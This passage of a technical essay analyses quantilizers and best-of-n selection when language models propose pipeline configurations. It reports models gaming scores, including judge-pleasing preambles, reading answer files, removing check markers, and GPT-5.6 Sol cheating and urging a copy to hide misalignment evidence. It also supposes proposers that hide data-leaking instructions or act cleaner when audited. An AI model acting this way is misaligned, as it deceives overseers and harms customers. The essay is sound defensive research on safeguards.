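To estimate the harmful fraction ε, the owners draw m configurations from the base distribution, without regard to score, and audit each one. If all are clean, ε is probably small but need not be zero. A clean result has probability (1 − ε)^m. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m,

because ln 20 is about 3. If the true fraction were above this limit, an audit would come back clean less than 5% of the time.

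If a configuration drawn from the base distribution is harmful with probability ε, best-of-n selects a harmful one with probability at most nε, and a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q does so with probability at most ε/q. If audits of m independent draws from the base distribution find no harmful configurations, the 95% upper confidence limit on ε is about 3/m. The corresponding limit on the risk after selection is about 3n/m for best-of-n and 3/(qm) for the quantilizer.

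| Selection rule | Limit on risk after m clean audits | Clean audits needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 3/m | 300 |
| Best-of-5 | 15/m | 1,500 |
| Best-of-10 or a 0.1-quantilizer | 30/m | 3,000 |
| Random pick from the top 5 of 50 | 30/m | 3,000 |
| Best-of-50 | 150/m | 15,000 |

With a pool of 50 configurations, picking at random from the top five instead of taking the highest-scoring one requires 12,000 fewer audits. At ten minutes each, 15,000 audits would take 2,500 hours.

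Even a suitable base may fail such an audit. If one configuration in 10,000 is harmful, best-of-50 has a risk of at most 0.5%, but an audit of 15,000 draws finds no harmful cases only 22% of the time. Finding one raises the limit on ε to about 4.7/m, which raises the limit on the risk of best-of-50 to 1.6%. The owners can't discard that case and keep counting. If they add a rule against it, they change the base and need fresh draws to test the new one.

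These figures also assume that auditors recognize every harmful configuration. If they miss half, the limits double and best-of-50 needs 30,000 clean audits. Testing each configuration on more tickets can help auditors recognize harm, but it doesn't increase m, because each configuration counts as one draw no matter how many tickets it handles.

For a single search, it is much less work for the auditors to inspect the winner than to audit the base. Auditing the base makes more sense when a program will run many searches and deploy the results unattended. A smaller random audit is still useful before any search, because it may reveal an unforeseen kind of exploit, which the owners can then forbid or remove from the score.

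Counting clean audits is an almost hopeless way to rule out rare, severe harms. After 15,000 clean audits, one configuration in 5,000 could still leak every customer's records. If a leak costs $10 million, the expected loss could be $2,000 for a random draw and $100,000 for best-of-50. Reducing the best-of-50 figure to $1,000 would take 1.5 million clean audits. Limiting the damage directly is far easier, for instance by letting the pipeline read only the records for the current ticket. Audits are better suited to moderate harms that occur often enough to appear in a sample.

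### Is imitating people safe enough?

The classic proposal for a base distribution is to weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer, which might reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. People would hardly ever do that, so the base distribution gives it a low probability, and a quantilizer can raise that probability only by a limited factor. For pipelines, the likely actions correspond to the configurations a company's engineers would write.

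One objection is that people's choices can be harmful. Engineers under pressure to close tickets may write brush-off instructions, and a base distribution that imitates them would produce such instructions at the same rate. The theory requires only that the average harm be low, but a company has to measure that harm rather than assume it is low because people made the choices.

A search usually samples from a model of people rather than from people themselves, which adds a further difficulty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this for agents that optimize a reward while staying close, in KL divergence, to a system that imitates trusted behaviour. A Bayesian imitator averages over many possible explanations of the behaviour it has observed, so it gives some probability to strange actions that it can't confidently rule out. The optimizer can then exploit those actions.

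Suppose an imitator has three equally plausible models of how a company's engineers write configurations.

| Kind | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 62% | 58% | 60% | 58% |
| Careful | 40% | 38% | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| Exploit | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

The average is the base distribution of the ticket example, but the 1% of exploits may come entirely from the imitator's uncertainty. A 0.1-quantilizer raises that share to 10%. To fix this, the paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which in this example would use the minimum column. The minimums add up to 96%, and a person chooses in the remaining 4% of cases. Exploits disappear unless every plausible model includes them. However, people may have to stay available indefinitely, and in an unfamiliar setting the models' predictions may differ so much that a person has to choose nearly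 every time.

If no engineer has yet built a pipeline with a particular tool, a language model asked to imitate engineers' choices has no examples and must extrapolate. Even where past choices exist, a very accurate model of one engineer facing one task might predict a single configuration with near certainty, leaving no alternatives to select from. Asking several engineers, or varying the examples they start from, would give a wider distribution, although some of the variation would then come from the examples rather than from anyone's judgement.

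A company could build a human base distribution by having engineers write configurations without seeing the scores. The time this takes depends heavily on the task. Carey and a volunteer recorded the Hopper plays in around four hours, but writing 50 original pipelines could take weeks. If auditors found all 50 harmless, the upper limit on the harmful fraction of the base distribution would still be about 6%. The company could safely choose among those 50 to the extent that it trusts the auditors, but it would have little evidence about the next pipeline that the engineers, or a model trained to imitate them, might write.

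## Which guarantees survive when a language model writes the candidates?

The density ratio cap holds for any proposer. Its proof uses only the probability that the proposer writes each configuration, so the cap applies to an engineer, a random sampler or a language model with complete information about how the score works. But the cap limits harm only to the extent that the proposer's configurations are harmless before selection.

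Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call a quantilizer's base distribution a "trusted" distribution and ask where such distributions come from. To trust a language model in this role, owners have to assume that it seldom writes exploits, that its proposals are independent, that it doesn't change, and that it has no aims of its own.

### When the proposer aims at the score

Prompting the model for "a pipeline that closes as many tickets as possible" may produce more brush-offs than prompting it for one that solves customers' problems. Exploits would then be common even before selection. The table shows the expected number of problems solved per 100 tickets as the share of exploits in the ticket example varies, with ordinary and careful configurations kept in their original ratio.

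| Exploits among proposals | Random draw | Best-of-5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.2 | 74.5 | 78.0 | 72.0 |
| 5% | 64.5 | 60.6 | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| 10% | 61.1 | 46.3 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 0.0 |

Best-of-5 does worse than a random draw once exploits exceed about 3.5% of proposals, although every bound still holds.

In one commercial case, a proposer found such an exploit. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran automated prompt tuning for contract and compliance review. One language model reviewed documents, a second rewrote the reviewer's prompt, and a third, the judge, marked the reviewer's explanations. The second model added an instruction to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms to which the judge gave higher marks. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but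 the reviewer's precision in finding defects did not change. The record of earlier edits contained no sign that the judge rewarded keywords.

The exact size of the jump is doubtful. The compliance test sets contain at most 19 cases, and no single set that small can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates may not be comparable. The unchanged precision matters more, because it means the higher pass rate did not reflect anything the owners wanted.

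A proposer can also write an exploit by accident. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, the proposer was revising the prompt for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the evaluation program couldn't read, and the program silently entered a 3 for every rating. Because a constant 3 was closer on average to the reference ratings than the judge's original ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search promoted the broken prompt. Hiding the score from the proposer would not have prevented this.

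### How often do current models exploit a score?

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, found cheating so often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a measurement of the model's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

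| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, but an outer search that records only passes would use the figure in the last row. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so the model evidently cheated in every attempt at them that could have counted. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program.

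Newer figures come from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, the next most honest model. The probability was 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek models and 78% for a Grok model.

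These numbers describe models doing tasks, often ones that offer an opportunity to cheat, so they don't measure ε, the exploit share of a proposer that writes pipelines. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that such rates depend on the task and on the program around the model, so they don't support general claims about larger or smaller models. Still, the 1% in the ticket example is an assumption, and these results give no reason to expect a real proposer's ε to be that low.

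They also matter more directly, because every configuration contains a model that does tasks. If the scoring environment has a loophole, that model may use it regardless of its prompt. In Wahi's early runs, the agents under test could open files left over from previous evaluations, which included the expected answers. They scored 100% on a 47-case contract test, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. Across six test sets, runs with access always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Here, almost any configuration with file access is an exploit, so a quantilizer has only exploits to draw from among the top scorers.

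More searching can make matters worse. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, so the gap between the two pass rates depended mostly on the hidden pass rate.

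The gap persisted as the agents made more attempts. For Codex and Claude Code it grew in later steps, and in several settings the worst tenth of runs got worse as the search continued. By contrast, a strategy that always kept the best version so far had a fairly flat typical gap, but it also produced the largest gap for Codex.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. But many other failures came from features that worked separately but didn't share information properly, and an honest programmer without enough skill can make the same mistakes. Either kind of program scores well and works badly, so the difference hardly matters for selection, but it does matter for predicting ε, because incompetence and deliberate exploitation may respond differently to a change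 of model or prompt.

### Repeats and feedback

The caps on the density ratio don't require independent draws. The proofs for rules that pick from a pool add up the probabilities of the individual draws, so they hold even if the proposals influence one another, as long as each proposal on its own follows the base distribution. For the same reason, the probability that n proposals include at least one exploit is at most nε.

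Two sharper results, the pool bound 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ and the KL formula for best-of-n, require independent proposals. With ε = 1% and 50 proposals, the pool bound is 39%, while nε is 50%, and a model that avoids repeating itself could reach 50%. The KL formula can fail too. If ten proposals always included exactly one from each tenth of the ranking, the best would be a draw from the top tenth. Best-of-10 would then be a 0.1-quantilizer, with a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, instead of 1.40. Under any form of dependence, the KL divergence is still at most ln n.

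Language models more often err in the other direction, by repeating themselves. Suppose a model writes 50 proposals that amount to ten ideas in five wordings each. The company pays to score 50 candidates but chooses among only ten. Picking at random from the top five then amounts to picking the top idea, because all five are the same idea. Audits also lose value, because 300 clean audits of such proposals count as only 60, which raises the upper limit on ε from 1% to 5%.

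Feedback weakens the guarantees more than repetition does. Once the proposer receives earlier scores, each proposal comes from a different distribution, and the proposer tends to imitate proposals that scored well. As a simple model, suppose a search makes 20 proposals, each with a 1% chance of being an exploit until the first exploit appears. The proposer then receives that exploit's high score, and half of all later proposals copy it.

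| Proposer | Chance of deploying an exploit, top scorer | Chance of deploying an exploit, random pick from the top four |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees scores | 18.2% | 5.0% |
| Copies a successful exploit half the time | 18.2% | 15.7% |

Feedback doesn't affect the first column, because a single exploit is enough to win. But it removes most of the benefit of softer selection, because exploits usually fill the top four places by the end. The cap still holds relative to the average exploit share over the whole search, but that share has risen from 1% to 5.4%, and an audit of first-round proposals would miss the increase.

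Feedback can also turn an error in the test data into an exploit that an independent proposer would rarely write. A data-loading bug in Wahi's system marked some contracts as compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses. The reviewing model correctly flagged the omissions, but the search counted this as a failure, so the proposer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

A limited guarantee survives if the proposer receives very little feedback. Suppose it learns only whether each proposal beat the best so far, which is one bit per proposal. In a dummy search, a coin flip replaces each of these bits. If there are b bits, the flips all match the true bits with probability 2^-b, and the proposer then gets the same feedback as in a real search. A real search is therefore at most 2^b times as likely to contain an exploit as a dummy search, and the owners can measure the dummy-search probability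 by auditing dummy searches.

With four proposals, the proposer receives three bits before writing the last proposal, so the factor is 8. With 20 proposals, the factor is over 500,000, which makes the bound useless. AFlow's proposer reads scores and logs, which contain far more than one bit per round, so no comparable bound applies.

### What a model update changes

Suppose the owners have shown that exploits make up at most 1% of what their proposer writes, and the provider then updates the model. If the update moves at most a fraction δ of the total probability, exploits could make up as much as 1% + δ. For δ = 2%, the limit on the risk from a 0.1-quantilizer rises from 10% to 30%. The owners can't measure δ directly for free text, so in practice they need new audits.

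Changing the prompt or temperature has the same effect as changing the model. METR believes that the surrounding prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often models cheat. CheatBench's results range from 11% to 78%, which suggests that switching to another company's model could change ε greatly, although the test doesn't measure pipeline writing.

Updates can also change the hidden cost of a configuration that stays the same. A configuration lists the models it calls by name. If a provider replaces one of them under the same name, a pipeline that auditors have cleared and that is already in use may start to treat customers differently, without any new search. The quantilizer's theorem treats the hidden cost c(x) as fixed for each configuration x. After such an update, the theorem applies to the new costs, and the old audits provide little evidence about them.

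### A proposer with aims of its own

Many hidden harms are unrelated to the score. If whether a pipeline leaks data is unrelated to how many tickets it closes, a quantilizer picks leaky pipelines no more often than a random draw does. An adversarial proposer could remove this protection by making leaky pipelines score well.

A model might hide an instruction to copy customer records in one of every 200 proposals. If those proposals rank at random, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one 0.5% of the time. If the model knows enough about the score to put them all in the top tenth, the quantilizer picks one 5% of the time. Taylor's theorem still holds in that case because it assumes the worst possible placement of harm, but the owners can no longer hope that the real risk is far below the bound.

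Demski and Garrabrant use the term *adversarial Goodhart* for cases in which an agent makes a proxy worse by intelligently manipulating it. They argue that such an adversary can arise without anyone building it on purpose, because a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies. Weak selection may not reveal them, because an adversary would rather wait until testing is over, and because adversaries that arise from optimization itself appear only once the optimization is powerful.

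The weak point under an adversary is therefore the estimate of ε, not the factor of 1/q. If one proposal in 200 is tainted, an audit of 60 proposals finds no tainted ones 74% of the time. A proposer might also write cleaner configurations when it can tell it is being audited. The owners can prevent that by generating all the proposals first and then choosing at random which to audit and which to score.

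Disguised harmful configurations are harder to deal with. If auditors recognize only one in ten of the harmful configurations they examine, 3,000 clean audits provide about as much evidence of safety as 300 audits that would catch every one. If a configuration behaves well until some date after deployment, testing it before that date won't reveal the harm, so only reading it or restricting its permissions can help.

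Evidence that current models would do this is thin. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, concealed misbehaviour and reasoned at length about its test environment. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that the behaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch, but said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.) A model that cheats to finish a task isn't necessarily pursuing its own plan across many proposals. But an owner who assumes that the proposer has no such plan would find that hard to verify.

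### Hiding the score from the proposer

The obvious remedy for a proposer that aims at the score is to hide the score from it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) gives some evidence that this helps. Its coding agent rewrites its own program, and the search keeps the new versions as possible parents for later ones. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop the agent's language model from claiming to have run tools when it had not. They scored each version with an automatic check for such false claims.

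After only two rewrites, one version reached a perfect score of 2.0, but the fault remained. The version had removed the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

The second-best version scored 1.67 and had made real progress on the fault. Choosing the top scorer would have kept the exploit, while picking at random between the top two would have kept the useful version half the time. This is one case from a search that scored each version on only three tasks, but it is the situation softer selection is meant for.

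In the same work's main experiments, the model proposing improvements saw the private tests for failed tasks but apparently did not exploit them. The researchers checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign that it had copied answers into the agent. Those experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about a proposer as prone to cheating as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hiding information only works if agents can't get it another way. *CausalGame* (2026) tests whether agents can work out a hidden causal structure by experiment. Across 13 models, the final reports in 20% to 62% of trials repeated the name of the scenario, which the agents should not have known. The researchers responded by masking the name and blocking access to the administrative parts of the test system.

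An impossible test case can detect leaks that nobody has thought of. Wahi discovered the exposed answer files because the expected answer to one of the 47 contract cases wrongly treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest reviewer would give that answer, so a score of 100% meant that the agents had read the answer key. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. They would miss an exploit designed to fail the planted case, and they would also miss the brush-offs in the ticket example, because those don't depend on knowing the answers.

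A proposer that can't see the score can't learn from its results. In Gideoni and colleagues' comparison, independent draws nearly matched an evolving search, which suggests that this loss is sometimes small. A compromise is to let the proposer read failed training cases but nothing from a separate held-out set. In Wahi's largest test, with 100 cases, this arrangement raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. The held-out gain was two cases out of 19. Both sets used the same kind of judge, so an exploit of the judge would also have raised both rates.

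Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that even a single overall pass rate leaks some information if it repeatedly determines which edits are kept. Reviewers' comments leak much more. Wahi's system lets the proposer revise a rejected edit up to three times after seeing the reviewer's objections, and Wahi admits that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better only at passing review.

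### Freezing the prompt and the version

Freezing the language model makes p a fixed distribution, so audits remain valid and the caps have a stable reference point. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) suggests that freezing also limits exploration. The paper studied how models find loopholes in regulations while researchers patch those already discovered. With the same number of attempts, best-of-n sampling from a frozen model and repeated prompting both produced outputs close to the model's initial ones. Training the model on the patched rules kept turning up new loopholes, and penalties or limits on KL divergence slowed this only slightly.

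A third method evolved the model's prompts without training the model. It found about as many loopholes as training did, although its strategies became less specific and less feasible. Owners therefore have to freeze the prompt as well as the model. If the proposer already writes exploits often, freezing it won't change that.

Owners who freeze the model version give up later improvements, and the provider can still withdraw that version. They can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on their own machines, but they have to pay for the hardware and may have to use a weaker model. Each planned upgrade then requires a new set of audits. Limiting the risk from best-of-10 to 1% takes 3,000 audits, as calculated earlier.

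### Using a weaker proposer

A weaker model should be less able to guess how a score works or disguise a harmful instruction, but the evidence is mixed on whether it exploits scores less. In *CausalGame*, stronger models generally repeated the hidden name more often. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden results, probably in part because they are worse programmers.

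A weaker proposer also writes fewer good configurations. Suppose that in the ticket example it lowers the share of exploits from 1% to 0.5%, but also lowers the share of careful configurations from 39% to 10%. Best-of-n then peaks at 70.4 problems solved per 100 tickets with 16 draws, compared with 74.5 with five draws from the original proposer. The company would pay for three times as much scoring and get a worse result. Switching to a weaker model makes sense mainly as a precaution against deliberate deception, because an auditor's ability to understand everything the proposer writes may then be worth more than a few points of performance. To reduce ordinary exploits, the owners would do better to audit samples from several models and choose the one with the lowest exploit rate.

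### Auditing before scoring

Automatic checks can remove some bad proposals before the search scores them. Wahi's system checks that an edited prompt still produces output in the required format and doesn't tell the model to read files or run commands, and that the edit stays within set limits. These checks take almost no compute. In one run for which Wahi recorded full token use, writing and reviewing the edit took about 15,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), while scoring took about 45 million.

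Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over roughly 50 rounds of tuning. Three were for instructions to use forbidden tools. Two were for adding too many examples, which happened partly because the proposer's instructions allowed more examples than the checks did. The count also includes the placeholder prompt, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

Six of the 13 were edits that passed the checks and were approved by a reviewing language model, but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a prompt is a poor way to predict how it will perform and is better suited to finding particular dangers, such as an instruction to mark unresolved tickets as closed.

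Human audits are slower but can catch things that no fixed rule covers. Suppose 10% of proposals are exploits, the search makes 20 independent proposals, and auditors recognize 90% of exploits. Without audits, the top scorer is an exploit 88% of the time. If the auditors first remove every exploit they recognize, this falls to 18%. At ten minutes each, the 20 audits take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The company can get the same 18% with much less work by scoring the configurations before auditing them. The auditors start with the top scorer and move down the ranking until a configuration passes. As long as the ranking doesn't influence their judgement, they end up with the same configuration as if they had audited all 20 first, and they need only 2.6 audits on average, or about 26 minutes. But unaudited configurations have to run during scoring, when they could read answer files or alter records.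 The automatic checks should therefore come first, and scoring should run on copies of the data, without access to live systems.

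## How strong should selection be, and how does repeated selection add up?

The best q maximizes the quantilizer's guaranteed true value, E_Q[s] − k/q, so owners need to estimate k, the average hidden harm of an unselected draw.

### A formula for q

Write each score as a percentile between 0 and 1, and measure k on the same scale, so that a hidden cost of 1 is as bad as dropping from the best configuration to the worst. The top fraction q has a mean percentile of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

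V(q) = 1 − q/2 − k/q.

Its derivative, −1/2 + k/q², is zero at

q = √(2k),

where the guaranteed value is 1 − √(2k).

| Base hidden cost k | Best q | Mean percentile | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.0005 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

If every exploit has a hidden cost of 1, k = 0.005 means one exploit in 200 draws. If every exploit has a hidden cost of 10, the same k means one exploit in 2,000 draws. Because q scales with the square root of k, making k 100 times smaller justifies making q only ten times smaller.

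The same calculation for best-of-n gives a guarantee of n/(n + 1) − nk, which is highest near n = 1/√k − 1. For k = 0.005, the best choice is 13 draws, which gives a guarantee of 0.86, slightly lower than the quantilizer's 0.90.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar rule for an agent that can settle in any state of its environment, where a fraction f of the states report a false reward. The agent visits every state, then picks at random among those with a reported reward of at least 1 − √f. The proof assumes that high rewards are reasonably common. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the maximum reward. The rule uses √f instead of √(2f) because the proof counts only the threshold reward for each honest state, not the group's average.

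If the score can also miss benefits of up to c, Carey's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, and the best q rises to √(2(k + c)), capped at 1. With k = 0.005 and c = 0.05, the best q is 0.33 instead of 0.1.

Percentiles treat every step in the ranking as equally valuable, which is often wrong. With actual scores, owners can add configurations from the top of the ranking down, as long as the next one scores higher than the value guaranteed so far. In the ticket example, k is 1 ticket per 100, and the guarantee reaches 78 once all the careful configurations are included. Ordinary ones score 60, so owners stop at q = 0.4. The percentile formula would give q = 0.14 and solve only 74.3 problems per 100 tickets, because it assumes that some careful configurations are better than others.

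Owners should set q before they score the pool. Otherwise, if a bug gave one exploit in a pool of 50 candidates a score of 1,000, the stopping rule would calculate a guarantee of 1,000 − 50 = 950 for that exploit and add no other candidates. Owners can avoid this problem by using scores from an earlier random sample to set q.

### When k is uncertain

For any fixed q, the guarantee falls linearly as k rises, so an owner gets the best expected guarantee by choosing q based on the mean of k, not its most likely value. If k is 0.0005 with 90% probability and 0.05 with 10% probability, its mean is 0.00545 and the best q is about 0.10.

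| Setting | Guarantee if k = 0.0005 | Guarantee if k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.03, for the likely value | 0.97 | −0.60 |
| q = 0.10, for the mean | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| q = 0.32, for the worse value | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Too much caution lowers the guarantee by at most 0.13 here, while too little lowers it by up to 1.28. Small mistakes matter much less. If k is really 0.005 and the owner's estimate is off by a factor of four in either direction, the guarantee drops only from 0.90 to 0.875.

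Audits can supply a cautious value for k. If no exploit causes more than 1 unit of harm, then 60, 600 and 6,000 clean audits limit k to about 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005 respectively, with 95% confidence. So 600 clean audits are enough to justify q = 0.1. Keeping the risk of harm at 1% would take 3,000, but the formula allows a risk of up to 5% in exchange for a higher score.

The forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes the same approach more generally. It would choose a quantilizer's setting from a generalization bound, a limit on how much worse a measure can be on new cases than on the cases used to check it. Its claim that this can "solve Goodhart's Curse" is too strong for configurations, because a bound from one proposer's output doesn't apply to another's, and auditors may overlook the same harms in every sample.

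Everitt and colleagues also point out that randomness helps when errors coincide with the states an optimizer prefers, but not when corrupt states are scattered at random. An owner with good evidence that hidden harm is unrelated to the score should therefore take the top scorer, since softer selection would lower the score without reducing the expected harm. With enough trusted judgements of true value, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune can set the selection strength from data instead of from a worst case.

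### Selecting each module separately

Many searches tune a pipeline one part at a time. HierFlow, for instance, picks the best small pipeline for each subtask. Suppose a support pipeline has five modules, which classify the ticket, retrieve documents, look up the order, write the reply and decide whether to close the ticket. The proposer writes options for each module independently, and the company quantilizes each module at q = 0.2.

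If each of five modules is sampled from the top-scoring fifth of its options, no option becomes more than five times as likely, but a complete pipeline can become 5⁵ = 3,125 times as likely. A harm that requires one particular fifth of the options in every module occurs in one in 3,125 unselected pipelines, but in every selected pipeline if those options score highest.

To compare this with selecting complete pipelines, suppose a pipeline's score is the average of its five module percentiles.

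| Method | Cap on the whole pipeline's density ratio | Average module percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Each module at q = 0.2 | 3,125 | 0.90 |
| Complete pipelines at q = 0.2 | 5 | 0.68 |
| Each module at q = 0.72 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Complete pipelines at q = 1/3,125 | 3,125 | 0.91 |

At either cap, selecting complete pipelines gives a slightly higher score, but modular selection takes far less testing. A company can find a top-fifth option for each module with a few dozen module tests, while finding a pipeline in the top 1/3,125 takes thousands of tests of complete pipelines. Because modular selection needs so little testing, a company can easily select much harder than it intended.

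The factor of 3,125 applies only to harms that depend on a combination of modules. If each module does its own hidden harm and these harms add up, selection multiplies each by at most five, so the total grows by at most a factor of five. For example, a reply module that insults customers does harm on its own. A leak usually depends on a combination, because one module has to read the records and another has to send them out.

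Quantilal control, the extension of quantilization to sequences of decisions, treats the additive case. It adds up the unknown penalties for the situations a process passes through, giving later ones less weight, and maximizes

expected reward − η × (largest density ratio),

where η sets the weight on caution. The ratio compares how often the new policy and the base policy visit each situation, not how likely each makes a complete history. The best policy needs to know only the current situation and the time step. With the usual exponential discounting, it doesn't even need the time step. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random.

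This avoids multiplying the caps only if each penalty belongs to a single situation. To cover a leak that depends on two modules, the description of the situation at the second module has to include the choice made at the first. If the description includes every earlier choice, the final situation is the complete pipeline, and keeping its ratio low requires as much restraint as softly selecting complete pipelines.

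People discussing quantilizers on forums have raised the same concern about plans, since each step can be something people often do even when nobody would carry out the whole plan. The same can happen with a prompt built from twenty choices between two equally common wordings. There are about a million possible prompts, and taking the higher-scoring wording each time makes one of them certain, even though no choice more than doubles the probability of any wording. One proposed remedy is to generate plans step by step and then use rejection sampling, which discards some of them at random so that the complete plans stay within the cap. This works only if the step-by-step rule can produce every acceptable plan.

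Choosing randomly among the top-scoring complete pipelines gives no protection if they all share a flaw. Everitt and colleagues describe this problem for policies that take different routes but all collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Their general agent chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, although they say it is unsuitable for practical use. A company can at least check whether its top pipelines differ in substance or all close tickets through the same brush-off step.

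### Ten rounds of best-of-8

The effects of selection also multiply over repeated rounds. In each round, the proposer writes eight edits of the current configuration, and the search keeps the highest-scoring result. Compared with keeping one of the eight at random, each round makes any particular edit at most eight times as likely, so ten rounds can make a sequence of edits up to 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as likely. The KL divergences of successive rounds add, for a total of at most 10 × (ln 8 − 7/8), or 12.0 nats.

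The search has scored only 80 configurations. A single best-of-80 over complete configurations would have a cap of 80 and a KL divergence of at most 3.4 nats. To reach 12.0 nats in one selection, the company would need about 460,000 candidates.

The factor of a billion applies to harms that build up over many edits. Suppose one edit in eight makes the pipeline slightly pushier about closing tickets, and pushier versions always score higher. After ten rounds without selection, the configuration contains 1.25 such edits on average, and the chance of six or more is 0.05%. With best-of-8, each round has a 66% chance of selecting a pushier version, which raises the average to 6.6 and the chance of six or more to 77%. An auditor who checks each edit separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

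The earlier bound of nε still holds, however, for a harm that arrives in a single edit. If every edit has at most a chance ε of introducing an exploit, whatever the current configuration, the bound is 80ε. Both figures also depend on the proposer not seeing earlier scores, because they leave out the extra selection that feedback adds.

To keep the total cap at 10 over ten rounds, each round could multiply probabilities by at most 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. That means quantilizing at q = 0.79, which is very little selection per round. The alternative is to grow many lineages without selection and quantilize once among the finished configurations. This also keeps the cap at 10, but it wastes a lot of work on lineages that an ordinary search would have dropped early.

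### One draw for a year, or a new draw every month

Drawing a new configuration every month spreads the risk of brush-offs without changing the average, as does drawing one for every ticket. The table assumes a pool of 50 configurations, a random pick from the top five, and exploits that make up 1% of proposals and rank first.

| Plan | Average months with an exploit | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one such month |
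|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for the year | 1.2 | 3.6 | 10% |
| New monthly draw from the same top five | 1.2 | 1.9 | 37% |
| New pool and new draw every month | 1.2 | 1.0 | 72% |

Redrawing from the same top five reduces the variation less, because an exploit in that group keeps coming back.

Frequent redrawing suits harms that grow with time, such as unsolved tickets. It also gives the company a chance to notice that reopened tickets jump in some months. But it is worse when one opportunity is enough to cause the harm. If the exploit sends out every customer's records on its first day, monthly draws from new pools raise the risk of a leak from 10% to 72%.

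### Redrawing until somebody likes the result

These figures assume that the company makes its draws on a fixed schedule and accepts every one. A manager who rejects a draw that looks disappointing and draws again is applying further selection. If the manager accepts one draw in four, this can make a configuration up to four times as likely as it was under the quantilizer alone, raising the cap for a 0.1-quantilizer from 10 to 40. If the manager prefers high closing rates, the exploit risk can rise from 10% to 40%, the same as for a 0.025-quantilizer.

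If the company allows at most d draws and then keeps any one of them, the cap is at most d/q, by the same reasoning as for discarded duplicates. Here d is the number of draws the manager was prepared to make, even if the manager accepted the first one.

Rejecting a draw because it fails an audit also counts as selection, but it removes known harms. If auditors reject 2% of draws, any harm they can't recognize becomes at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely, which is usually worth accepting. The company should write down the grounds for rejection beforehand so that auditors don't start rejecting draws just because they look weak.

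### A procedure for the ticket company

1. **Freeze the proposer.** The company fixes the model version, prompt and temperature, and shows the proposer no results.
2. **Filter.** A program rejects every proposal that can write to the order database or issue refunds above a limit.
3. **Audit.** Staff inspect 300 random proposals that passed the filter, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. If they find an exploit, they correct the score or add a rule, then start again with fresh proposals. After 300 clean audits, exploits make up at most 1% with 95% confidence. Since an exploit can hide at most 100 unsolved tickets per 100, k is at most 1.
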